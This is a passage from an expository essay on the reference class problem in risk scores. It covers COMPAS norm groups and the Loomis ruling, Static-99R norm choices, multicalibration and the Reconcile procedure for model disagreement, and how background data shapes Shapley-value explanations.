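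The department also said that the larger, more recent sample would make the scores more valid, which seems too strong. Changing the norm group keeps people of the same sex in the same order, apart from ties, so it can't make COMPAS much better at distinguishing those who will reoffend from those who won't. It mainly changes how many people get each label. With a Wisconsin norm group that pools everyone, prisoners are also still ranked against a mix of prisoners and people in the community. About 83% of the assessments in the draft's two samples came from the community, and in a norm group with similar proportions, prisoners would still tend to score high.

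The department planned to keep adding new assessments to the norm group. This would keep the group current but make deciles harder to compare over time. If everyone the department assessed became riskier, the norm group would too, and the deciles would gradually stop showing the change.

### What the court was told

The choice of norm group came up in the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge cited this among the reasons for ruling out probation. At a later hearing, an expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't even know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

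The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). But it required future sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores to warn judges that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population, and that such tools need new norms as populations change. The department had already moved new assessments to Wisconsin norms, so the warning about a national sample was out of date for those. The lack of a validation study was the more serious problem, because the 76,776 assessments show how a person ranks in Wisconsin but not how often people with that rank reoffend.

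Loomis also objected to COMPAS's use of gender. The state replied that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. The court accepted that using gender makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average. This is a good argument for reporting separate reoffense rates for men and women, but a weaker one for ranking them separately. If women's raw scores tend to be lower, a woman will get a higher decile than a man with the same raw score, even if she is less likely to reoffend.

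### Two reoffending rates for the same score

Static-99R is a points table for men with a record of sexual offences. It is not an AI system, but its developers publish their norms in detail, so it shows what happens when a norm group supplies a rate as well as a rank. An assessor scores ten items from a man's records. For example, being 60 or older at release subtracts three points, previous sexual offences add as many as three, and having had a stranger as a victim adds one. The total ranges from −3 to 12.

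The developers offer two sets of norms. One comes from routine samples of relatively unselected men from correctional systems. The other comes from high-risk samples of men whom officials had already selected as risky or in need of treatment, including some whom Canada had held until the last day of their sentences. Under the 2016 norms, a score of 2 meant a 5.6% chance of a new sexual offence within five years in the routine samples and an 11.3% chance in the high-risk samples. The chance is higher in the high-risk samples because officials had often selected these men for reasons that the ten items don't cover.

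Seung Lee and Karl Hanson updated the routine norms in 2021, which lowered the figure for a score of 2 to 4.6%. They judged that a change of this size was unlikely to affect many decisions, according to a summary by Palo Alto University, since risk factors outside the table matter much more. Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, give these estimates of the percentage who reoffend:

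| Score | Routine, 5 years | High-risk, 5 years | Routine, 10 years | High-risk, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 17.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| 8 | 31.0 | 36.3 | 40.9 | 48.5 |

The choice of norms matters most for men with low scores. At a score of −1, the five-year reoffending rate is three and a half times as high under the high-risk norms as under the routine ones. At a score of 10, the two rates are almost the same, at 48.4% and 48.7%. The gap narrows as scores rise because each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45 in the routine samples but only by about 1.28 in the high-risk samples. A plausible explanation is that men with low scores whom officials still considered dangerous probably had some other serious problem, while a high score was enough by itself for a man to be selected for the high-risk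 group.

Lee and Hanson found that the overall level of reoffending differed between the routine samples by more than chance would explain, but the increase in risk from one score to the next did not. The ranking of people by score therefore carries over from one population to another better than the rates do. This partly supports an earlier critique. *Alice In Actuarial-Land* argues that the norms lack representative samples and a uniform measure of reoffending, and that the rates for a given score vary widely between samples. Unstable rates are a good reason not to take a probability directly from the table, but the table can still help decide whom to treat first.

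The same score can give a very different impression as a rank than as a rate. A man with a score of 6 is at the 94th percentile of the developers' Canadian norm group, but under the routine norms he has about an 18% chance of being caught for another sexual offence within five years.

### Which norms fitted in Sweden

Reoffending records can show which norms fit a particular population. Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, examined men convicted of sexual offences in Sweden in the 1990s who had undergone a court-ordered psychiatric investigation. Of the 100 men with complete data and at least five years of follow-up, 11 were convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. The high-risk norms were developed partly with mentally disordered offenders in mind, but their prediction of 20.18 was further from the actual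 number than the routine norms' 15.75.

The routine norms clearly came closer, and the difference between 15.75 and 11 was small enough to be due to chance. Baudin and colleagues used the 2016 norms. Applying the 2021 rates to the same hundred scores lowers the routine prediction to about 14, which is closer still.

The study left out 46 men because of missing data or short follow-up, and 44% of them had a psychotic disorder, compared with 18% of those it included. The remaining men may therefore have been more like a routine sample than the original group. The study also counted only convictions, while some of the norm samples also counted charges, so the Swedish total may be low by comparison. Despite these limitations, the result is evidence against choosing norms by how well a description like "mentally disordered" seems to match.

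### Experts who choose norms for one side

The choice of norms can have serious consequences in US cases about "sexually violent predators", because some states let courts detain a sex offender after the prison sentence ends if a mental abnormality makes the person especially likely to reoffend. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who evaluate people for these cases. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour routine norms and five-year rates, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour high-risk norms and ten-year rates. Experts employed by state agencies were closer to the prosecution's experts, though they were more likely to say that choosing a norm group was difficult.

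In the 2021 tables, these preferences would give a man with a score of 2 a rate of either 4.6% or 19.1%. Both figures are fair estimates, but they cover different men and different periods. A judge who hears only one of them cannot tell how much of it comes from the man's record and how much from the expert's choice of table.

The survey doesn't show that the experts were dishonest. Working for one side may gradually shape an expert's views, but lawyers may also hire experts who already hold the views they want. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* covers both explanations, and the survey can't separate them. Either way, a court could often guess which norms an expert used from who had hired them, which shouldn't be possible if the choice depended only on the man being assessed.

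Helmus and colleagues tell evaluators not to pick norms to sway the reader. They recommend the routine norms unless there is strong evidence for the high-risk norms. An evaluator could get such evidence by scoring the man on a second instrument, which covers risk factors that Static-99R leaves out, and comparing the result with the averages for the two kinds of sample. In one example, a man scores 6 on STABLE-2007. The average in routine samples is 7, so the evaluator uses the routine norms. In another, a man scores 30 on a different instrument, and the average in high-risk groups is 27.2, so the high-risk norms are appropriate. Evaluators could still choose the second instrument to suit their side, but the other side can check the comparison more easily than a general impression that a man seems high-risk.

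### Local norms and small samples

For COMPAS, the earlier question about fit is easier to answer than those about data and further divisions. An agency allocating a fixed number of places needs to rank people within the population competing for them. Local norms work well for this, and any agency with a few thousand assessments can produce them. Ranks from any norm group, local or national, are a poor basis for deciding whether someone is safe to release, because that decision requires a rate.

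The main difficulty with rates is having enough data. Baudin and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 1,000 cases, including 100 reoffenders, for stable estimates when about 10% reoffend. The routine five-year norms for Static-99R easily exceed this, with 7,244 men and 483 reoffenders. The high-risk norms are based on 860 men and 164 reoffenders for five years, but only 350 men and 98 reoffenders for ten years, and prosecution experts tended to prefer those rates. The Swedish sample is far too small to provide its own norms.

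Most local agencies would have the same problem. Suppose a county releases 200 men a year and 5% of them commit another sexual offence within five years. It would need ten years of releases to get 100 reoffenders, and another five years to follow the last group. By then its local norms would be based partly on releases from 15 years earlier, and the county might have changed its sentencing or treatment in the meantime.

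The routine norms are therefore the best default when an agency has little data of its own, and using the high-risk norms requires specific evidence about the man. If the increase in risk per point is stable and only the overall level varies, an agency can take the increase from the large national samples and estimate the level from local records. In Sweden, the increase per point was almost the same as in the routine norms. Multiplying the routine odds at every score by about 0.6 would make the predicted total match the 11 men who reoffended, and would lower the 2016 figure for a score of 2 from 5.6% to about 3.5%.

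This method needs much less local data than a full table because it estimates one number, not a rate for every score. That number can still be quite uncertain. Eleven reoffenders in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%. This range includes the 15.75% that the routine norms predicted and narrowly excludes the 20.18% from the high-risk norms.

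## Calibrating predictions to many groups at once

If an agency rescales a risk table to fit its own records, as one could with the Swedish data, the predictions will be right on average for the people in those records. They may still be too high for the older men and too low for the younger ones. With enough data, a computer could check and correct the average prediction in thousands of groups, so one might hope that learning from data could settle the choice of reference class.

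Calibrating predictions to many groups at once can settle part of the reference class problem. If the people who built two models are willing to check both against enough of the same data, the models' predictions can't go on disagreeing about a large share of a population. But this doesn't produce a correct probability for any particular person, and someone still has to choose the population that the data come from.

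### From groups to individuals and back

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes two ways of connecting a group's rate with a person's risk. One starts from groups. To find the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, we choose characteristics such as age, sex and smoking, and use the death rate among people who match him on all of them. Doctors presumably did something like this when they told Angelina Jolie, who carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer.

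As with John Smith, the answer depends on the characteristics we choose. We might hope that the rate would settle down as we matched Sam on more of them. Dawid calls the value it would settle at the "deep" risk, but sees little evidence that such a value exists. Such evidence would be hard to get, because we run out of people who match Sam long before we have used all the facts about him.

The other approach starts with a probability for each individual, however someone arrived at it, and uses groups only to test these probabilities. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster passes the simplest test, which compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A stricter test makes this comparison separately for each forecast value, but the forecaster passes again because every forecast is 50%. The forecaster fails if we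 test only the odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test lets us pick days, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days, using anything the forecaster knew at the time.

This last test is so strict that it almost determines the forecasts. Dawid proved in the 1980s that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass the test for every such selection of days, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero over time. So many groups together can tightly constrain a person's probability, even though no single group determines it.

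The result holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the test doesn't determine the probability for any single day, or for Sam. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that pass for every possible sequence of weather.

The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information. Suppose a forecaster who knows only when it rained in the past gives a 40% chance of rain on certain days. Another, who also knows the wind speed and temperature, gives a 10% chance on half of those days and a 70% chance on the other half. Both can be perfectly calibrated given what they know.

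Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but that we can still have some confidence in a forecaster whose predictions have passed suitable tests. More detailed information makes those tests harder to pass. For decisions such as parole, Dawid suggests it might be worth restricting an assessment to a few simple characteristics, which the law could specify, so that others can check the resulting probabilities against the records.

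### What a score of 8 means

People who want risk scores to be fair often ask for calibration within groups such as races, so that a score means the same thing for everyone and a judge can read it without considering race. A score of 8 would meet this standard if, for example, 80% of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants who score 8 go on to reoffend. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that an 8 could still mean different things for different people, because everyone belongs to many groups.

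In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the percentage of each group that has the outcome the algorithm predicts.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80 | 80 |
| Black, aged 20 | 100 | 60 |
| White, aged 35 | 100 | 60 |
| White, aged 20 | 90 | 70 |

Each row averages 80%, so if we read an 8 as an 80% chance, the scores are calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. They aren't calibrated by sex, since the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Calibration by race gives the judge no reason to prefer the 80% figure.

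Adding sex to the list would help Emily, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, we can group together all the people it got wrong, and its predictions for that group will be off. Hu also notes a problem with the "same meaning" argument: we can know that calibration makes everyone's scores comparable only if we know that the list includes the right class for each person. But if we could work out the right class, we could look up its rate and wouldn't need the reassurance from calibration.

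Hu is right that calibration doesn't determine what a score means for one person, but the objection is weaker against calibration as a test of a model. We can't identify the people a model got wrong until we know the outcomes, so that group is no more useful for prediction than "everyone who paid, plus Alfred" in the rodeo example. Dawid's tests allow only groups we can identify beforehand, and an imperfect model can pass them. In practice, the amount of data limits how many such groups we can check.

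### Consistency and multicalibration

A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class is within a preset tolerance of the observed rate. In Hu's example, a model that gives everyone an 80% chance is consistent with the class of white people, but its prediction for women is 12.5 percentage points too high.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, means calibration within every group of a large, possibly overlapping collection. It is stricter than consistency with each group because the predictions have to be right at each predicted probability. Among the women to whom a model gives a 30% chance, about 30% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other prediction and group. This can also be seen as consistency with a longer list of classes, including ones like "women to whom the model gives 30%".

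Ordinary calibration can hide serious errors. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Lunjia Hu (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a disease well on average but badly for patients with an unusual medical history. These patients are so few that the errors barely affect the overall figures, but a doctor shouldn't use the model to treat them.

A simple method achieves multicalibration. It finds a group on the list where the observed rate differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance. It then adds Δ, the observed rate minus the average prediction, to the prediction for every member of the group.

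This always makes the model more accurate, as measured by its squared error (also called the Brier score). That is the average of (f − y)², where f is the prediction for a person and y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. The repair changes a group member's squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², which is a fall of 2Δ(y − f) − Δ². The average of y − f over the group is Δ, by definition, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Nothing changes for people outside the group. Therefore

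fall in squared error = group's share of the population × Δ².

A repair can make the prediction worse for some members of the group, and it can also make the average prediction wrong for another group. For example, lowering the predictions for women will make the average too low for 20-year-olds if most of them are women and their average was right before. We then have to raise the predictions for 20-year-olds, which may make the average for women wrong again. The repairs eventually stop because each one lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero. Suppose we repair only groups that contain at least 5% of the population and have a gap of at least 0.05. Each repair then lowers the squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, so a model that starts with a squared error of 0.1 needs at most 800 repairs.

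This assumes that we know the true rate in each group. In small groups, we may end up adjusting predictions to fit chance variation. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that divides each group's error by the error that chance would typically produce in a group like it, then reports the worst result. They found that the measure was noisy without this adjustment. Users can name any groups where they suspect problems, or let the software form groups by repeatedly splitting people on randomly chosen characteristics.

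More groups and smaller tolerances require more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum number of cases needed, which applies even to fairly short lists of groups. For ordinary probabilities, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that the number of cases needed grows roughly as the cube of 1/error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for estimating a single rate.

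So someone has to decide which groups to include, and Gopalan and Hu say the choice depends on the available data and computing power. It should also depend on what the predictions are for. In Höltgen's umbrella example the stakes were the same every day, but when the stakes vary, the probabilities should be calibrated on each set of cases with the same stakes. A life insurer that sells policies for £10,000 and for £1 million needs accurate death rate predictions for the holders of each kind of policy. If the predictions are accurate only for customers as a whole, the insurer can predict how many will die but not how much it will have to pay.

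### Making two models agree

More than one model may pass every check on the list. Suppose we add sex to race and age in Hu's example. One model gives every man a 92.5% chance and every woman a 67.5% chance. Another gives each person the figure in the table. Both are consistent with all six classes (Black people, white people, 35-year-olds, 20-year-olds, men and women), but the first gives a 35-year-old Black woman a 67.5% chance and the second gives her an 80% chance. Machine learning researchers call this model multiplicity, a term that usually refers to several models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same people.

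We could catch the first model by checking Black women separately. But other pairs of models may pass the longer list too, and we can't keep adding groups forever. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) instead uses the disagreement between two models to find the group that needs checking. In the example, the first model's predictions are more than five points higher than the second's for Black men of 35, Black women of 20 and white women of 35. It predicts an average of about 76% for these people, but the true rate is about 67%, so it is wrong. Hardly anyone would have thought of checking that class, and a rule against classes defined with an "or", like Kyburg's and Pollock's, might have excluded it.

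Roth and colleagues call their procedure Reconcile. It takes two models, a tolerance for differences between predictions, and the share of the population on which we are willing to let the models disagree. It then works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than the tolerance. Stop if these people make up less than the permitted share of the population.
2. Split them into those for whom the first model predicts more and those for whom the second does.
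3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate. This gives four gaps. Square each gap and multiply it by the share of the population in that part.
4. Take the largest of the four results, shift that model's predictions for that part by the gap, and go back to step 1.

The procedure works because of the split in step 2. Without it, the cases where the first model predicts more could cancel out the cases where it predicts less, and the two models' averages might be equal. Within each part, the same model gives the higher prediction for everyone, so the averages must differ by more than the tolerance, and the observed rate can't be close to both.

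For example, suppose the first model predicts 0.7 and the second 0.4 for a tenth of the population, their predictions match for everyone else, and the observed rate in that tenth is 0.5. Correcting the first model, which is 0.2 too high, would lower its squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Correcting the second, which is 0.1 too low, would lower its squared error by only 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Reconcile therefore changes the first model's prediction from 0.7 to 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.05, predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 still count as a disagreement, so the next round raises the second model's prediction to 0.5 as well. Both models are now more accurate than they were at the start.

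The procedure has to stop for the same reason that repairs for multicalibration do. If α is the permitted share of disagreement and ε is the tolerance, Roth and colleagues prove that

number of rounds ≤ 16 × (sum of the two starting squared errors) ÷ (α × ε²).

Suppose both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and we want their predictions to be within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. The number of rounds then scales as 0.1 ÷ 0.05³, which is 800. If we also want 95% confidence that the result carries over from a sample to the population, and we reuse the data efficiently, the number of cases we need scales as √0.1 × ln(20) ÷ 0.05^3.5, or about 34,000.

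These two figures leave out constant factors, so they aren't guarantees. With the constants, the formula above gives 25,600 rounds, which is still easy for a computer. The amount of data is a bigger problem. With the same tolerances, the explicit sample-size formula in Roth and colleagues' theorem gives roughly a billion cases, which is more than most agencies have, and that guarantees agreement on only 90% of people. The number of cases doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person.

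However, experiments suggest that this worst-case formula, like many others, is very pessimistic. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried Reconcile on five datasets, including one of COMPAS scores and one on German credit. They built pairs of models that had similar accuracy but disagreed about individuals. The procedure converged quickly, and the models ended up making almost identical predictions. Behzad and colleagues treated each dataset as if it were the whole population, so their results are stronger evidence that the procedure is fast than that the models would agree about new people.

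Roth and colleagues explain that model multiplicity is common, even though Reconcile works so well, because developers usually choose the best model of a particular type, such as a decision tree of limited size, and several models of that type may be equally good. A repaired model doesn't have to belong to the same type, which can be a drawback in some settings. For example, an assessor can add up the ten items of Static-99R by hand, but not if the table comes with a few hundred corrections for oddly defined groups.

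### What agreement leaves open

Two models that agree can both be wrong. In the example above, both models ended up predicting 0.5 for a tenth of the population. Suppose half of those people have a medical condition that neither model uses, and the true rate is 0.9 with the condition and 0.1 without it. A third model that used the condition could lower the squared error by another 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016, which is four times the gain from the first correction. Reconcile wouldn't find this improvement, because it stops when the two models agree.

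Roth and colleagues say they guarantee "agreement", not "truth". They describe two possible worlds whose rain records would look the same, so no amount of data on outcomes would reveal the true probabilities. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, rain is certain on half the days, chosen at random before time began, and impossible on the rest.

They also suggest a way to keep improving a model after the first two models agree. The owner sets aside some data, and anyone who thinks the model is wrong about some group can challenge it. If the group and the error are both large enough, the owner accepts the challenge and repairs the model. The same data can be used to test a huge number of challenges, because each successful one lowers the squared error, so only a limited number can succeed. This seems a sensible way to handle disputes about reference classes, because someone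 who thinks a model ignores an important class can propose it without having to show that it is the one right class for anybody.

But a person may not care whether the models agree about other people. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% on whom two reconciled models still differ. They reply that there are few enough people like Kasey that we can send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is better for them. This is reasonable for an insurer but harder for a parole board, since using the prediction that is better for a prisoner may put someone else at risk. The reply also doesn't help Alfred at the rodeo, because he is the only person in the relevant class.

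The people in Kasey's position may also have a lot in common, because all of the remaining disagreement could be over one small minority. After reconciliation, the models' average predictions for a class can still differ by up to α divided by the class's share of the population, plus ε. If α and ε are both 0.05, the limit is 0.15 for half the population and 0.55 for a tenth of it. For a group of 5% the formula gives 1.05, which is no limit, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

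Behzad and colleagues found that when they reconciled a series of models one after another, the final model was accurate for a minority group if at least one of the models was, as long as the group was large enough. Averaging the models' predictions, a common way to combine them, doesn't guarantee this.

Models whose predictions agree within a tolerance can still lead to different decisions. If a court detains people whose predicted risk is above 50%, predictions of 48% and 52% lead to opposite results. According to Behzad and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues extends Reconcile so that the models also agree on what to do.

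All of these results assume a single population, which is their most important limitation for choosing a reference class. "95% of people" means 95% of the population the data were drawn from, weighted by how likely each person was to be drawn. Roth and colleagues note that if the sampling doesn't match the population of interest, the models may still disagree about many people in it. Two models reconciled on probationers in New York could differ widely about prisoners in Georgia, or agree about them and both be wrong. The builders of the two models have to agree on which data to use before they start, and Reconcile can't resolve a disagreement about that choice.

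### Do deep networks solve the problem?

Buchholz (2023) is more optimistic about learning from data, claiming in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that deep neural networks can overcome the problem in some settings. A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to reduce error on known examples.

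Buchholz argues that these networks can meet Reichenbach's and Salmon's criteria of narrowness, reliable statistics and homogeneity at once. This is hard to do with traditional statistical methods when there are many features, because of the trade-off Cheng described between fitting chance patterns in a sample and leaving out features that matter.

Large networks often avoid this trade-off. As a model grows, its error on new cases typically falls and then rises, as traditional statistics predicts. But once the model is big enough to fit the training examples perfectly, further growth can lower the error again, often below its previous minimum. This may be because the usual training method tends to find solutions with small weights, which give irrelevant features little influence. Buchholz infers that such a network uses all and only the relevant features, and so in effect finds a class that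 is both narrow and homogeneous. The large number of examples makes the statistics reliable.

Buchholz acknowledges that training may get stuck on a solution that isn't the best, that tiny changes to the input can cause some networks to make errors, and that the argument assumes new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Reconcile needs the same assumption.

Even where these conditions hold, the argument works better for some tasks than others. Buchholz's main example is image classification, where the input nearly determines the answer. If a picture clearly shows a cat, almost every picture like it also shows a cat, so it makes little difference which class of similar pictures we use. But two people with the same criminal record may differ in whether they reoffend. A network that fits its training examples perfectly will have learned which of those people reoffended,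 but this doesn't give a probability for someone new. Buchholz deals with the accuracy of predictions and sets single-case probabilities aside, so this limits the argument's scope without showing a mistake in it.

Model multiplicity is a more serious difficulty, and Roth and colleagues say it can arise in neural networks of a fixed design. Two networks may be equally accurate on new cases overall and still give Emily different predictions, so good accuracy doesn't show that either has found the right reference class for her. Their owner could use Reconcile to reduce the number of people on whom the networks disagree, but would need data that neither network had trained on, from the population where the owner plans to use them.

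## Background data in Shapley-value explanations

If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, the applicant may ask how much of this was due to income and how much to missed payments. Developers often answer with Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the score. These shares depend on which other people the developer compares the applicant with. The same income can count in the applicant's favour relative to one group and against the applicant relative to another, even though the applicant, the model and the score haven't changed.

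### Dividing a score among features

Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. If the players join the game one at a time, each gets credit for the amount the winnings rise when they join. This amount usually depends on who is already playing. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining.

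If v(S) is what a set of players S can win together, and there are n players in total, then

Shapley value of player i = sum over all sets S without i of weight(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where weight(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!, and |S| is the number of players in S. The weight is the share of all orders in which the players in S join before i and everyone else joins after.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing a game's winnings that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, players who never contribute get nothing, and a player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares of each.

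To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, dates from 2017. The difficulty is in defining v(S), because a model that needs both income and missed payments can't produce a score from income alone. The software therefore fills in the features outside S with values from other cases, called background data:

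v(S) = average over background cases r of f(x's values for the features in S, r's values for the rest).

Here f is the model and x is the case we want to explain. When S is empty, v(S) is the model's average output for the background cases. When S contains every feature, v(S) is f(x). The attributions share out the difference between the two, so

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the background.

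Shapley-value attributions divide up the gap between one person's score and a group's average score, but Shapley's four conditions don't determine which group to use. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares several methods whose developers all appeal to those conditions. The methods gave very different attributions for the same prediction, even with exact calculations, because they filled in the absent features differently.

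### One applicant, two backgrounds

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 10 × missed payments.

An applicant with an income of 50 and one missed payment gets 25 − 10 = 15.

First, let the background be everyone who applies to the bank. Their average income is 40 and they average two missed payments, so their average score is 20 − 20 = 0. Filling in the applicant's income raises the average score from 0 to 5, and then filling in the applicant's missed payments raises it to 15. So income gets +5 and missed payments get +10. We get the same credits if we start with missed payments, because in this model the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other.

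Now let the background be the applicants the bank approved, who have an average income of 70 and an average of 0.2 missed payments. Their average score is 35 − 2 = 33. The attribution for income is 0.5 × (50 − 70) = −10, and the attribution for missed payments is −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8. They add up to −18, which is 15 − 33.

Changing the background data has reversed both signs and the order of importance. The bank could truthfully write to the applicant that both features helped, the payment record more than income, or that both hurt, income more than the payment record. The two letters don't conflict because they compare the applicant with different groups, just as John Smith's chance of reaching 61 depends on which group he is counted in.

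The model's weights, 0.5 and −10, don't depend on the background. In this example, neither does the difference between two applicants' attributions. A second applicant with an income of 60 would get an income attribution of +10 against all applicants and −5 against approved ones, which is 5 points higher than the first applicant's in both cases. The same is true of any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. If features interact, the difference between two applicants can change with the background.

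### Three ways to fill in a feature

Choosing a background also involves choosing how to draw values from it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines three ways to do this and proposes a checklist for reporting such choices.

The simplest way to fill in absent features is a single baseline, which replaces each one with a fixed value, such as zero or the population average. Independent filling, also called marginal or interventional filling, uses many background cases and ignores what we know about the applicant when choosing them. Conditional filling uses only cases that match the applicant on the features already present. Independent and conditional filling are guaranteed to agree only if the features are unrelated.

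Income and missed payments are probably related. Suppose applicants with an income of 50 average 1.5 missed payments, and applicants with one missed payment have an average income of 45. With conditional filling, knowing only the income gives an average score of 25 − 15 = 10, and knowing only the missed payment gives 22.5 − 10 = 12.5. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6.25. Missed payments add 12.5 if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 8.75. The total is still 15, but some of the credit has moved from missed payments to income, because a higher income is a sign of fewer missed payments.

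Conditional filling can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly show this with two toy models for hiring furniture movers. One hires all men and no women, and the other hires only men who are good lifters. Of the applicants, 10% are women who aren't good lifters, 40% are men who aren't, and 50% are men who are. The table gives the attributions for a man who is a good lifter, whom both models hire.

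| Filling method | Men-only model: sex | Men-only model: lifting | Men-who-lift model: sex | Men-who-lift model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Independent, whole cases | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Independent, one feature at a time | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Every combination equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The men-only model doesn't use lifting, but conditional filling splits the credit evenly between sex and lifting, because every good lifter among the applicants is a man and so anyone who lifts well will be hired by the model. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see only half of its effect. Merrick and Taly prove that with independent filling, a feature that can't change the model's output gets zero credit whatever the background data.

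They find it counterintuitive that most methods give lifting far more credit than sex in the other model, which requires both. But this seems reasonable if the question is what sets this man apart from the other applicants, since nine in ten of them are men and only half are good lifters. The even split in the last row comes from comparing him with a different population, in which women and men are equally common and equally likely to lift well.

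Independent filling can create impossible people. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, give the example of a 35-year-old loan applicant whose life stage is recorded as "middle". When SHAP keeps the age and takes the life stage from someone aged 63, the model has to score a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage. In this example, life stage was the most important feature, with an attribution of +0.23. When they allowed only combinations consistent with the database, its attribution fell to zero and age became the most important feature. They computed both results exactly, so the difference wasn't due to sampling.

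The correction brings back some of the problems of conditional filling. If a model used life stage and ignored age, fixing the age would also fix the life stage, so age would get half the credit for life stage's effect on the score. Someone checking which inputs a model uses should therefore prefer independent filling, even though it creates impossible cases. Someone who wants to know what the applicant's age reveals about the likely score has a reason to preserve the links between features. Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

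### The background as a question

Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the background deliberately, because it determines what the explanation is about. They draw on work in psychology suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a more normal one. For example, if grading software gives a student's essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−. The background should then be the essays that got an A−, because comparing the student's essay with every essay in the class would answer a different question.

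They tested this on a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. When the background was all applications, which averaged 0.14, recently opened accounts explained most of the difference (0.10). The applicant's address contributed 0.03, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to zero. When the background was accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, those three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and recently opened accounts were still the main factor, at 0.11. Changing the background therefore had a smaller effect than in the invented bank example, but an applicant who saw only the first explanation would have thought that credit score and debt were irrelevant.

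The contrast with a group is easier to interpret when split into contrasts with its members. Merrick and Taly prove that, with independent filling of whole cases, an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member. In the bank example, the income attribution of +5 is the average of positive attributions against applicants who earn less than 50 and negative attributions against those who earn more.

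Such an average can hide large attributions that nearly cancel out. A model of bicycle rentals predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour, and the average attribution for the time of day was only 3 rentals. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual hours, the time of day had the largest attribution of any feature. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

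In another case, a model predicted that a highly educated person was unlikely to have a high income. Averaged over comparisons with everyone in the data, education had an attribution of only −0.01. Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons into five clusters with similar attributions. In one cluster, with 2% of the comparison cases, education was the main reason for the lower prediction, with an attribution of −0.47. In another, with 55% of the cases, every attribution was close to zero because those people were much like the person being explained. Clustering is a useful check on any background because it shows whether dividing the group further would change the explanation.

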